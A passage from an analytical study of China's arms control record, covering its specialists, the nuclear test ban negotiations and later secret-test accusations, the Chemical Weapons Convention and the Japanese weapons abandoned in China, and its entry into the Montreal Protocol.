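China joined the main treaties before the 1997 department existed, so the department cannot have caused it to join. When China joined the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, its only specialists were a few diplomats, a few analysts and some officers in training. Its weapons scientists had worked on arms control for only a few years when it joined the NPT. Medeiros calls the growth of the whole arms control community a largely reactive process, and the dates support that description.

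He also compares three conditions inside China that helped or hindered change in its export policies. Acceptance of the principle behind a commitment mattered most, followed by foreign policy priorities and then institutional capacity. Capacity affected whether the government could keep its promises more than whether it wanted to make them. China's nuclear industry, for instance, began to study safeguards and export rules because IAEA membership and foreign reactor deals required it to.

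The NPT decision is the best case for influence in the other direction, from experts to policy. Medeiros reports that the arguments of Richard Garwin, an American physicist, apparently helped to persuade the Beijing weapons institute to support joining. But Medeiros's 2001 article explains the decision without relying on scientists' influence. In it, he names two changes abroad as the "necessary (and possibly sufficient)" conditions: progress in US-Soviet arms control and growing support for the treaty among developing countries. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, denies that progress came from Chinese experts learning to think like Americans. She says it came when China's leaders believed that other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas. Even if experts were not the reason for the decision, they may have made it easier by telling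 the leadership what had changed abroad and what China would give up by joining.

Specialists mattered more once China was helping to write the rules. The test ban required over two years of coordination between the Foreign Ministry, the army and the weapons institutes, and even the secretive missile force joined the discussions. Diplomats and weapons scientists disagreed over whether to sign, but both could work out what China would give up under each clause. In this case, expertise was nearly a precondition for negotiating well, though not for joining.

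It is harder to show that the new offices then drew China into further commitments. If they had, its commitments should have multiplied after 1997. But China signed the test ban and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two treaties that most limited its own weapons programmes, before the department opened. It has since accepted some further nuclear commitments but has stayed out of every new treaty that would have required it to give up weapons.

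China did become more active. From 1999 its diplomats campaigned against American missile defence in newspapers, at the UN and in Geneva. In Geneva they demanded negotiations on weapons in space and implicitly made these a condition of their support for talks on bomb material. Washington refused, and the Geneva conference deadlocked. Medeiros takes the campaign as proof of how skilled the Chinese had become, even though it failed to stop the American programme.

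Specialists also served their employers. After the United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over missile sales, experts at China's main rocket institute began to study the international guidelines on missile exports. That year a network of aerospace exporters also started a journal on foreign arms markets. Medeiros concludes that much of its research on the guidelines was meant to find out how much the companies could still sell. Unlike a foreign ministry office, which gains work and standing from negotiations, an exporter's research office may gain more from finding gaps in an agreement.

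### Larger but less influential

China now has far more specialists than in the 1990s, but their influence on nuclear policy appears to have shrunk. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, finds that Xi Jinping's concentration of power has increasingly sidelined traditional nuclear experts, while the army has gained more freedom. His most telling evidence is that senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were arguing that the existing arsenal remained largely credible shortly before foreign researchers discovered three large fields of missile silos in 2021. Zhao says many still do not understand the military reason for the expansion. He relies partly on private conversations, and his finding concerns decisions to build weapons more than the conduct of negotiations, but negotiators are poorly placed to bargain over missiles if they do not know why their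 government is building them.

Sha's 2021 speech also suggests a shortage, since he called for better training and more professionals. Although he had founded the arms control department, he wanted arms control diplomacy to protect the modernisation of China's forces and did not advocate restraint for its own sake. He also suggested that China reconsider following the missile export guidelines and attach conditions to its promise to the United States never to use nuclear weapons first.

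Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a Chinese tradition of arms control with similar priorities, which puts military development ahead of reassuring other states and relies on secrecy. He expects the growth of China's arsenal to challenge this tradition. If China became more confident that its weapons would survive an attack, it might do more to reassure other states, according to Rust's (2025) summary of the argument in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Its specialists would then face unfamiliar work, since China has never held bilateral arms negotiations like those between Washington and Moscow.

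The specialists' work has also come to cover more subjects. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that China's 1995 arms control white paper dealt with weapons of mass destruction and conventional forces, while the 2025 one has a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. In March 2026 China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed a statement on American use of AI in cyberattacks among the activities of its arms control department.

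## The test ban: accepting a limit on China's own weapons

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is the strongest evidence that China sometimes joins agreements that require a significant sacrifice. It bans all nuclear explosions, and Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. China stopped testing in July 1996, two months before it signed.

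### What a ban costs a country with few tests

A nuclear test shows designers whether a warhead works and gives them measurements to use in later designs. Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, counts 1,032 American tests, 210 French ones and 45 each by Britain and China. Britain was better placed than China despite the equal count, because it had used the American test site in Nevada since 1962 and worked closely with American designers, while China had no such partner.

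China could still have had a working arsenal under a test ban. At a meeting in Beijing in June 1993, the physicist Richard Garwin told Chinese nuclear experts that engineers find the flaws in well-tested warheads by taking them apart, not by exploding them, and that a country with a small stockpile can keep it reliable by rebuilding its old designs. His remarks appear in *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), notes that NRDC, an American environmental group, made for limited circulation.

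A test ban mainly constrains new weapon designs, because nobody can be sure that an untested one will work. The United States could rely on computer simulations and the records of a thousand explosions. China had far fewer records and was in the middle of its first major programme to modernise its nuclear forces. Its experts complained in 1993 that a ban would preserve American and Russian superiority. They also worried that the United States might one day build effective missile defences, which would make it harder for China to retaliate after an attack with its existing weapons.

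### Bargaining in Geneva

On 5 October 1993 China exploded a nuclear bomb underground at Lop Nor, its test site in Xinjiang. The other four nuclear powers had all suspended testing by then. VERTIC, a small non-governmental group, located the explosion using public satellite images and a few laptops linked to seismic monitors, and published the details within hours. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Beijing first tried to pass the explosion off as an earthquake and then had to admit the test.

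UNIDIR says this embarrassment led to China's first public promise to conclude a test ban "no later than 1996". But *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou 1998), by the army colonel who had earlier defended the NPT, dates the promise to 5 October, the day of the explosion. Governments rarely draft such a commitment in a few hours, so China had probably prepared it before the test. Gill and Medeiros also infer from Chinese leaders' steady support for the 1996 date that the leaders had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier.

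In practice, China treated 1996 as the earliest acceptable date for concluding the treaty, as well as the latest. Its delegates complained of being rushed, and in 1994 they joined France and Britain in resisting the chairman's plan to present a complete draft.

The other nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt very small explosions. In private talks, the United States favoured a limit equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France between 100 and 300 tonnes. China proposed to ban every weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", although UNIDIR reports that China would have wanted a limit of about 500 tonnes if there had to be one. The strict wording suited China because countries with more advanced laboratories could learn more from tiny explosions. France and the United States accepted a complete ban in August 1995. In March 1996 China dropped its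 own wording and moved towards an Australian text that prohibits any nuclear explosion without defining one.

China wanted one large exception to the ban, for "peaceful nuclear explosions" used in work such as mining or excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried these and given up after finding environmental problems and little economic benefit. Sha, who also led China's delegation in these talks, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not permanently renounce a promising technology. Most other delegations objected that a nuclear device for digging is practically the same as a bomb. China proposed reserving the right for the five recognised nuclear powers. India then suggested extending it to any country that had already carried out a peaceful explosion. India had exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974, so its amendment would have given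 China's rival the same right.

Many delegates assumed China planned to trade this demand for something else. Gill and Medeiros think the demand also bought China time for more weapons tests. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop testing after one more explosion. At about the same time it began to compromise, and on 6 June Sha accepted a temporary ban on peaceful explosions.

Canada's delegate had told the Conference on Disarmament that nobody there supported allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, but Canada then helped China reach a compromise. Any party may ask a review conference to consider allowing them. That conference would have to recommend an amendment unanimously, and a second conference would have to adopt it unanimously. One country can block the amendment at either stage, so China got its principle mentioned in the treaty but has almost no chance of using it.

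China gained more on inspections, though it didn't get the limit it wanted on the evidence used to request them. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. If something looks suspicious, inspectors may visit the site. China feared that the United States would use its own satellites and intelligence to justify visits to Chinese military sites, so it wanted requests to rely only on evidence from the shared network. The treaty lets countries use their own technical information too.

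The two governments also disagreed about how an inspection should begin. Washington wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop them, while Beijing wanted the Council to approve each one first. Medeiros reports that they settled the matter between themselves, based on a Chinese formula that requires 30 of the Council's 51 members to vote for an inspection.

China stopped testing nuclear weapons even though it received nothing on no first use, an issue its weapons scientists had ranked above testing. In 1993 the scientists told their American visitors that China might stop testing by September 1996 if all the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China proposed that the test ban treaty include an article on security assurances, but the final treaty has none.

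### Six tests in 25 months

China tested nuclear weapons more often while it was negotiating the test ban. It carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, compared with about three at its long-term average rate. It also tested in July and August for the first time, outside its usual season, which Gill and Medeiros take as a possible sign of urgency.

The test of May 1995 caused particular offence. On 11 May the conference that made the NPT permanent called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" over testing, and four days later China exploded a bomb of 85 to 110 kilotons. The Chinese military had planned the test for early May, but diplomats from the other nuclear powers reportedly persuaded Beijing to wait until the conference was over.

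In August, Japan's parliament responded with a resolution against Chinese testing, and the government froze grant aid for the rest of the year. Some analysts believe that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. However, most of Japan's official funding took the form of cheap loans, which Japan considered suspending in 1996 but did not. After China had stopped testing and signed the treaty, the two governments opened talks on about $5.3 billion in new loans. In March 1997 Japan announced that it would restore the grants.

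People also protested outside Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, the former Soviet republics close to Lop Nor. Their governments complained formally about damage to the environment. President Jiang Zemin said that China understood their concerns but that there was no evidence of harm. France, which had resumed testing in September 1995, carried out its last test in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing.

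China still carried out two more tests in 1996, so the pressure did not stop the programme before its planners were ready. It probably did more to discourage China from prolonging the testing. When China announced its moratorium on 29 July 1996, it described the decision as partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". That wording presented giving in to pressure as admirable, but it fits the idea that China cooperates partly to avoid disapproval, especially from developing countries.

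### The dispute in Beijing

China's weapons scientists and many officers accepted the idea of a ban but said China was "not technically ready" for one. They wanted more tests because the other nuclear powers had done so many, and because the United States was spending heavily on ways to maintain its warheads without testing.

The Foreign Ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. It added that a ban would show good faith towards the disarmament promise in the NPT, help keep the world calm while China's economy grew, and encourage the United States and Russia to reduce their arsenals. Sha was especially active in making this case to the military leadership.

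The two camps did not divide neatly into soldiers and diplomats. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions was unreasonable. Zou, a serving officer, wrote in 1994 that a test ban was inevitable, and later worked in the delegation in Geneva.

The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. The announcement of the moratorium praised at length the scientists, workers and soldiers of the nuclear programme for their "indelible historical feats", apparently to console the losing side. Gill and Medeiros point out that the winning arguments concerned China's national interests. The record contains little evidence that the leaders had come to see security as something countries achieve together.

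### Had China finished testing?

If China already had the data it needed, the ban required it to give up less than it seemed. The best evidence for this is in the notes of the 1993 meeting. The Chinese scientists said that China had carried out 38 tests and needed "only a few" more, for work on explosives that are less likely to go off by accident. China then carried out seven more, one in October 1993 and six starting in June 1994, which roughly matches what the scientists had said. China also gave way on peaceful explosions only when it was nearing its last test.

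In 1999 the Chinese government said that China had learned to build neutron bombs and small warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. If that is true, its leaders may have felt fairly secure about signing the test ban in 1996. But Beijing was rebutting an American accusation that it had stolen warhead designs, so it had a strong reason to exaggerate how early it had succeeded.

Other evidence suggests that China did give something up by accepting the ban. In 1993, the scientists were not sure they could finish testing by 1996, and the military still wanted to continue after the extra tests. China also doubled its pace of testing before the ban, which it would have had no reason to do if the ban were not going to restrict it.

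China may also have given up more than it first intended. Sha had said during the talks that China would stop testing once the treaty entered into force, and some delegates suspected that it meant to continue until then. Gill and Medeiros think the leadership may have agreed to the treaty in principle believing it could do so. The treaty has never entered into force, so on those terms China could have kept testing for decades.

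China most likely completed a minimum test programme and then gave up the further tests that its weapons designers wanted. Delaying reduced the sacrifice the treaty required but did not eliminate it.

### Signed but not ratified

The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named countries have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it indefinitely. In his 2016 Wilson Center interview, Sha says the negotiators took the list from IAEA information on which countries had nuclear capabilities. The list includes the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Pakistan and Israel.

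China, Russia and Britain had all insisted on including those three. Zou writes that China held firm on this point in the last stage, and on protection against abuse of inspections. The United States and Australia had suggested ways for other countries to bring the treaty into force without a holdout, but China preferred the strict rule, which protected it from being bound by a ban while India remained free to test.

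India said it would not join and blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly instead. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. China signed two weeks later, immediately after the United States.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Sha blames American conduct for China's failure to ratify, and in 2014 he wrote that, in his personal opinion, China would "definitely follow" if the United States ratified. American conduct is only part of the explanation, because Russia ratified in 2000 without waiting for the United States, and China could have done the same. The American refusal gives China an excuse to wait, which leaves it freer to resume testing if the United States does and avoids a vote that its own weapons designers might resent.

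China has meanwhile taken part in much of the treaty's work. It hosts 12 monitoring stations, according to Sha. The CTBTO, which is preparing for the treaty to take effect, lists certifying a Chinese laboratory as an important step still to come. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called on all five nuclear powers to honour their moratoria. Sha argued in 2016 that, in practice, the ban was already in force and that the danger of a violation was "rather small".

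### The accusation of secret tests

That confidence has not lasted. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to match the American position. This left the treaty without nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed it but have no ratification in place, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. At the end of October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the American military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also said Russia and China were testing in secret, which China denied.

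In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China at the Conference on Disarmament of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China hid its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China rejected the accusation and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own testing.

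The monitoring data do not settle whether China conducted a test. The CTBTO said its network had recorded nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. It later described two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, that were too weak for it to identify their cause. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, a New Paradigms Forum commentary, cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study of what such networks can detect. The study found that, without special concealment, they can identify explosions of a kiloton or more anywhere, and of about a tenth of that size in many regions of hard rock. The commentary calls the American claims "highly credible", partly because decoupling makes a test harder to detect, but this shows only that China could have hidden a test.

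A test of that size would be useful to weapons designers. UNIDIR describes the work of two American physicists who calculated in the 1990s that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would let designers partly check new versions of the device that triggers a thermonuclear bomb. If the accusation is true, China has broken its moratorium and escaped part of the limit it accepted in 1996, though it has still given up the full-scale tests it carried out until then.

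Inspectors at Lop Nor might be able to find out more. But CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, points out that no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, and that the United States and China are among the countries preventing this.

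## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Japan's abandoned weapons

Foreign inspectors cannot yet visit Lop Nor, but by March 2025 they had carried out 710 inspections elsewhere in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspection system is the most intrusive of any arms treaty open to all states. Inspectors can visit private factories, and any member can demand an inspection of a site it finds suspicious. China signed the convention in January 1993, before it signed the test ban, and ratified it in 1997. Gill and Medeiros count that ratification as the second time China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons, after the test ban.

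### Routine inspections of industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, medicines or ballpoint ink, so a government could hide a weapons programme in ordinary factories. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Members must also declare many plants that make no listed chemical but could be adapted to do so.

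Governments report each year on every plant above a certain output, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. Its inspectors check that the report is accurate and that the plant is not also making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, of which 130 were at plants that make no listed chemical.

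China has more of these plants than any other country. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), China declared 1,450 sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect, about 28% of the world total. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo* (2026), the head of China's delegation to the OPCW says that China has received more than 540 industry inspections and that none left an issue outstanding. Outsiders cannot check this because the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential.

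China became less supportive of inspections as the treaty took shape. In 1987 its delegate in Geneva, Fan Guoxiang, told other governments that they should destroy their stockpiles and production plants under international verification, as long as inspectors protected industrial secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union were then deadlocked over verification, so China gave up nothing by taking this position. In August 1992, when the text was almost finished, Fan's successor, Hou Zhitong, complained that it covered "an extremely large number" of plants that had nothing to do with weapons. He called the inclusion of factories making chemicals for space programmes "totally unreasonable" and said the rules would interfere with industry in developing countries. Both speeches appear in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). China signed five months later with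 these rules in place. It now asks the OPCW to spread inspections more evenly between regions and to add no further burden on industry.

### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX, any member can accuse another of breaking the convention and ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in that state's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so. Otherwise, inspectors go to the edge of the site and negotiate how much they may see, a procedure called managed access. The accused state can cover equipment and put away papers unconnected with chemical weapons, but it must then find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

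China worried that a rival would request a challenge inspection to look inside military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. When he signed the convention, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said it had "drawbacks, especially concerning verification". In a declaration attached to its ratification, China said that states must not abuse challenge inspections or use them to compromise other countries' national security.

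An incident in the summer of 1993 showed why Beijing was worried. The United States suspected that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and kept it out of the Persian Gulf until a joint Chinese and Saudi team had searched it. The team found no such chemicals. The ship's owner demanded $12.93 million in compensation, but Washington refused to pay, pointing out that China had consented to the search. The convention gives an accused state a little more protection, because its Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive inspection.

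The *Yinhe* search came after China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it cannot have shaped that treaty. It probably hardened China's position in the test ban talks, which opened a few months later. In those talks China won a rule that the test ban treaty's council must approve each inspection before it starts, whereas the chemical convention's council can only vote to stop one. No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether China would admit the inspectors.

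China has also resisted giving the OPCW new powers. In 2018 it was one of 24 members that voted against letting the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years in a row because the budget paid for that work. Shen maintains that the convention gives the OPCW no authority to assign blame.

### A duty aimed at Japan

Japan used poison gas widely during its war in China from 1937 to 1945. A Chinese government white paper counts 1,791 documented attacks and more than 200,000 casualties (CGTN, 2025). NTI's *China Chemical Overview* cites a lower estimate of just over 80,000. At the end of the war, the Japanese army buried its remaining shells or dumped them in rivers. By China's count, these shells have since killed or injured more than 2,000 people.

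Article I of the convention obliges each member to destroy chemical weapons in any place under its control, whoever made them. Under that rule alone, China would have had to pay to destroy the shells the Japanese army left behind.

In July 1991 experts sent by the Japanese government confirmed that there were Japanese chemical weapons in north-east China. In February 1992 China proposed in Geneva that any country that had left chemical weapons on another's territory must dispose of them at its own expense. The proposal did not name Japan, but the Japanese ambassador, Mitsuro Donowaki, rejected it as aimed at his country. He said Japan would take responsibility for the weapons through bilateral talks with China. In April China's Foreign Ministry publicly demanded for the first time that Japan destroy them.

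The convention includes the rule China had proposed. Article I requires each member to destroy "all chemical weapons it abandoned on the territory of another State Party". Article II defines these as weapons that a state left behind after 1 January 1925 without the other country's consent, which covers everything Japan left in China. The verification annex requires the abandoning state to supply all the money, experts and equipment, while the country where the weapons lie must provide only "appropriate cooperation". The abandoning state had to finish the work within ten years of the convention's entry into force, though the Executive Council could allow more time.

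The convention does not provide compensation for people injured by the weapons. China asked Japan for such compensation separately in 1996, and in 2009 Japan's Supreme Court rejected two appeals by Chinese victims.

### Ratification in the final week

The convention needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect. Hungary became the 65th in autumn 1996, which set the convention to take effect on 29 April 1997. China's legislature had approved ratification by the end of 1996, but the government waited. On 24 April 1997 the US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and China and the United States both ratified it the next day.

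The timing suggests that China did not want to accept inspections before it knew that the United States would. But both countries also faced a deadline, because only members could vote in the OPCW's first meetings or have their nationals hired as inspectors, and many details of the rules for inspecting industry were still undecided.

Countries that stayed out also faced trade penalties, which the Montreal Protocol had already used for goods such as refrigerators. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they could export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a guarantee about how the buyer would use them. These chemicals make up a small part of the world's chemical trade, so the penalty was modest, but it would have been awkward for a country whose chemical industry was growing quickly.

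A country could not stop the Chemical Weapons Convention from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, so it gained little by holding out. China can block the test ban treaty this way, which may explain why it ratified the convention but has left the test ban unratified for 30 years.

### China's own weapons

In 1989 a Chinese official told a conference in Australia that China "neither possesses nor produces chemical weapons". When it ratified the convention, China declared that it had once run a small offensive programme but had dismantled it. The two statements are compatible if the programme ended before 1989. In 1996 the US Defense Department described a larger programme, saying that China had funded chemical warfare work since the 1950s and had turned a wide variety of agents into weapons.

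China declared former production plants but no stockpile of its own. The plants have since been destroyed under OPCW supervision, according to NTI. China was not unusual in having such plants, since 14 countries declared a total of 97 (UNIDIR, 2026). By China's account, it had already ended its weapons programme, so joining the convention removed its means to restart one. This constrained China, but less than the test ban did.

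American doubts about this account faded over the following decade. In 2001 the State Department concluded that China had an active offensive research programme and possibly a secret stockpile. In 2005 it said it lacked the information to tell whether such research was continuing. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had declared all its past work, and it cited a spill of a blistering agent at a pharmaceutical factory that China should have declared. A report the next year found the declaration of the old programme accurate. By the early 2020s the department was again refusing to certify that China complied, this time because of research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people.

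The United States has never used its right to demand a challenge inspection in China. It may have thought its evidence was too weak, or feared that China would demand an inspection in return. The strongest accusation, made in 2001, rests on intelligence that the US government has not published and soon backed away from.

Chemical exports caused more immediate trouble. Less than a month after China ratified the convention, the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies and individuals for selling Iran ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons, though it said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. China called the charge groundless. In December 1997, China tightened its licensing rules for chemical exports, and the next year it added ten chemicals from the Australia Group's control list to its own controls.

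### Counting the shells

In 1996 a Japanese team estimated that Japan had left about 700,000 chemical shells in China. China's first estimate was 1.8 million, and it called the Japanese findings "neither complete nor accurate". Neither government had an inventory, because the Japanese army had buried the weapons in secret. In a paper for other OPCW members, Japan (2023) says that in 1993 it gave China material on wartime production and troop deployments, in 2005 material on the sites of arsenals and depots, and material from interviews with six former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. Such records show where the army kept its shells but not necessarily where it buried them. The two governments also had opposing interests, because a higher estimate meant Japan would have to pay more.

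Most of the Japanese estimate came from Haerbaling, in Jilin province, which supposedly held some 670,000 shells. By 2008 the estimate for the site had fallen to between 300,000 and 400,000, and OPCW (2017) put it at 330,000.

In a memorandum of July 1999, China and Japan agreed on how to remove the weapons. Japan accepted its responsibility as the abandoning state and promised to provide the facilities, experts and money. China agreed that Japan could destroy the weapons on Chinese soil, which Shen calls an enormous concession. This was also practical, because many shells were too corroded to move safely even within China. The plan was to build a large plant at Haerbaling and send mobile units to places where smaller numbers had been found.

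Work was due to begin in 2000, but Japan destroyed nothing for another ten years. In 2008 Tokyo prosecutors arrested four executives of the consulting firm behind the project's main contractor, on suspicion of misusing 300 million yen of public money. The first mobile unit started work near Nanjing in September 2010. Others followed at Shijiazhuang, Wuhan and Harbin.

| Deadline | Progress at about that time | New deadline |
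|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Nothing destroyed | 2012 |
| 2012 | One mobile unit at work; no destruction yet at Haerbaling | 2016, or 2022 for Haerbaling |
| 2016 | Haerbaling plant open since December 2014; about 46,000 items destroyed by May 2017 | 2022 |
| 2022 | About 65,900 items destroyed by March 2023 | 2027 |

The Executive Council approved each new deadline, and China agreed each time. It had little choice, because the convention sets no fine for lateness and only Japan would pay for the work. Japan blames the delays on corroded shells, northern winters and a long suspension during the Covid-19 pandemic. By March 2022 Japan had spent about €3.1 billion, or more than €47,000 for each item destroyed by spring 2023. China blames a lack of effort and says Japan still has not provided full and accurate information about where the weapons are.

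The work has since become much faster. In October 2022 Japan started using new destruction chambers at Haerbaling with 12 times the capacity of the earlier model. By 31 January 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 items, according to the OPCW, so it destroyed well over half of them in the previous three years.

That is 86% of the 174,417 items declared, but the declared total covers only weapons that have been dug up. Even if every item declared since March 2023 came from Haerbaling, workers had recovered fewer than 115,000 there. Either the estimate of 330,000 is much too high or more than 200,000 shells are still in the ground. If they are still there, the work would last about seven more years at the recent pace.

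Japan is therefore likely to miss the 2027 deadline too. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025) says Japan reported a 6.8% fall in its spending on the project that year. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) says Chinese diplomats told an OPCW conference in November 2026 that Japan had cut the budget by a further 22%. They presented their case to more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries. Two months earlier, China had taken the OPCW's director-general and diplomats from 12 countries to see the digging in Jilin. The delays endanger people who live near the shells, but they also help Beijing diplomatically. In March 2026, Shen moved directly from the missed deadlines to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan and a warning about Japanese rearmament.

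### Did the abandoned weapons bring China in?

Japan's abandoned weapons were probably less important to China's decision to sign the convention than its later attention to them suggests. China had told the UN in 1982 that chemical weapons should be prohibited, ten years before it raised the issue of the Japanese shells in Geneva. By 1993 it had other good reasons to sign. It regarded its own programme as over, and the treaty would make the United States and Russia destroy the world's largest stockpiles under the same rules as everyone else. China had long complained that the NPT imposed no such requirement for nuclear weapons. It also wanted to repair its reputation after Tiananmen.

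But the clause on abandoned weapons did remove a serious obstacle. Without it, the Chinese government would have had to open its factories to foreign inspectors and also pay to destroy shells that Japan's invading army had left behind. The Communist Party bases part of its claim to rule on the war against Japan, so it would have found those terms very hard to defend at home. Japan had already offered to deal with the weapons in private talks, but the convention turned that offer into a legal duty with a deadline and outside inspectors. China would probably have joined a chemical weapons ban anyway, but it might not have done so in time to be a founding member if it had been required to pay for destroying Japan's weapons.

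## The Montreal Protocol: money, technology and trade restrictions

The clause on abandoned chemical weapons spared China a cost that Japan had caused. In the talks on the ozone layer, China went further and asked richer countries to pay for closing and converting its factories. It stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol until they agreed, then joined in June 1991. This is the clearest case in China's record of a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit that a state receives for joining or keeping an agreement.

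### The price of joining and of staying out

The ozone layer shields living things from harmful ultraviolet light. Two groups of industrial chemicals do much of the damage to it: CFCs, used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used to put out fires. The Protocol set deadlines for cutting both. China used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year, so it qualified as an Article 5 party and would have had ten years longer than rich countries to comply. The Protocol also promised developing countries subsidies and help with technology, but it created no fund to pay for them.

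China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol. They argued that developed countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost, while poor countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) gives figures that support the complaint: when states signed the Protocol, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs.

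China's bargaining power came from the CFCs it might produce later. It still used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but by 1989 it had 12 factories making them, compared with India's four. According to a projection that Pfluger cites, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could add as much CFC production as the world's total in 1986, even if all four kept to the Protocol's rules for developing countries. A spokesman for China's environmental agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on producing the chemicals.

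Staying out of the Protocol was costly too. Article 4 bars trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them or are made with them. Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs would lose their markets in every member country. Article 4 also threatened China's supply of the chemicals, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. In 1991 China imported 40% of the CFCs and 10% of the halons it used.

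### What the ministries wanted

Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began in 1984 to study how ozone loss would affect China and how China might speed it up. Her research attracted national attention and prompted Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a UN working group on the ozone layer in Rome in May 1986. This was the first time China took part in the negotiations.

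In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing. Zhao and Ortolano reconstruct the debate in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, largely from interviews Zhao held with officials in 1997. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and skills to replace CFCs and feared slower growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that imported substitutes would ruin domestic producers, most of which had only just opened. The Ministry of Light Industry, which was responsible for the refrigerator makers, wanted to join so that they could export. It replied to the planners that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm if substitutes were available.

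Tang's research helps explain why China took part in the talks so early, but the ministries argued mainly about trade. They settled their differences by agreeing that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid. This satisfied both the planners, who would not have to pay for the change, and the refrigerator makers, who would keep their foreign markets.

In 1989 China set out its conditions for joining the Montreal Protocol. Pfluger reports that China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund at a conference in London. Zhao and Ortolano report that Chinese delegates submitted a written proposal at the first meeting of the Protocol's members, in Helsinki. China wanted industrialised countries to provide all the money and to supply substitutes "free of charge". That September it joined the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, which requires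 no cuts. China disagreed about who should pay but did not object to protecting the ozone layer.

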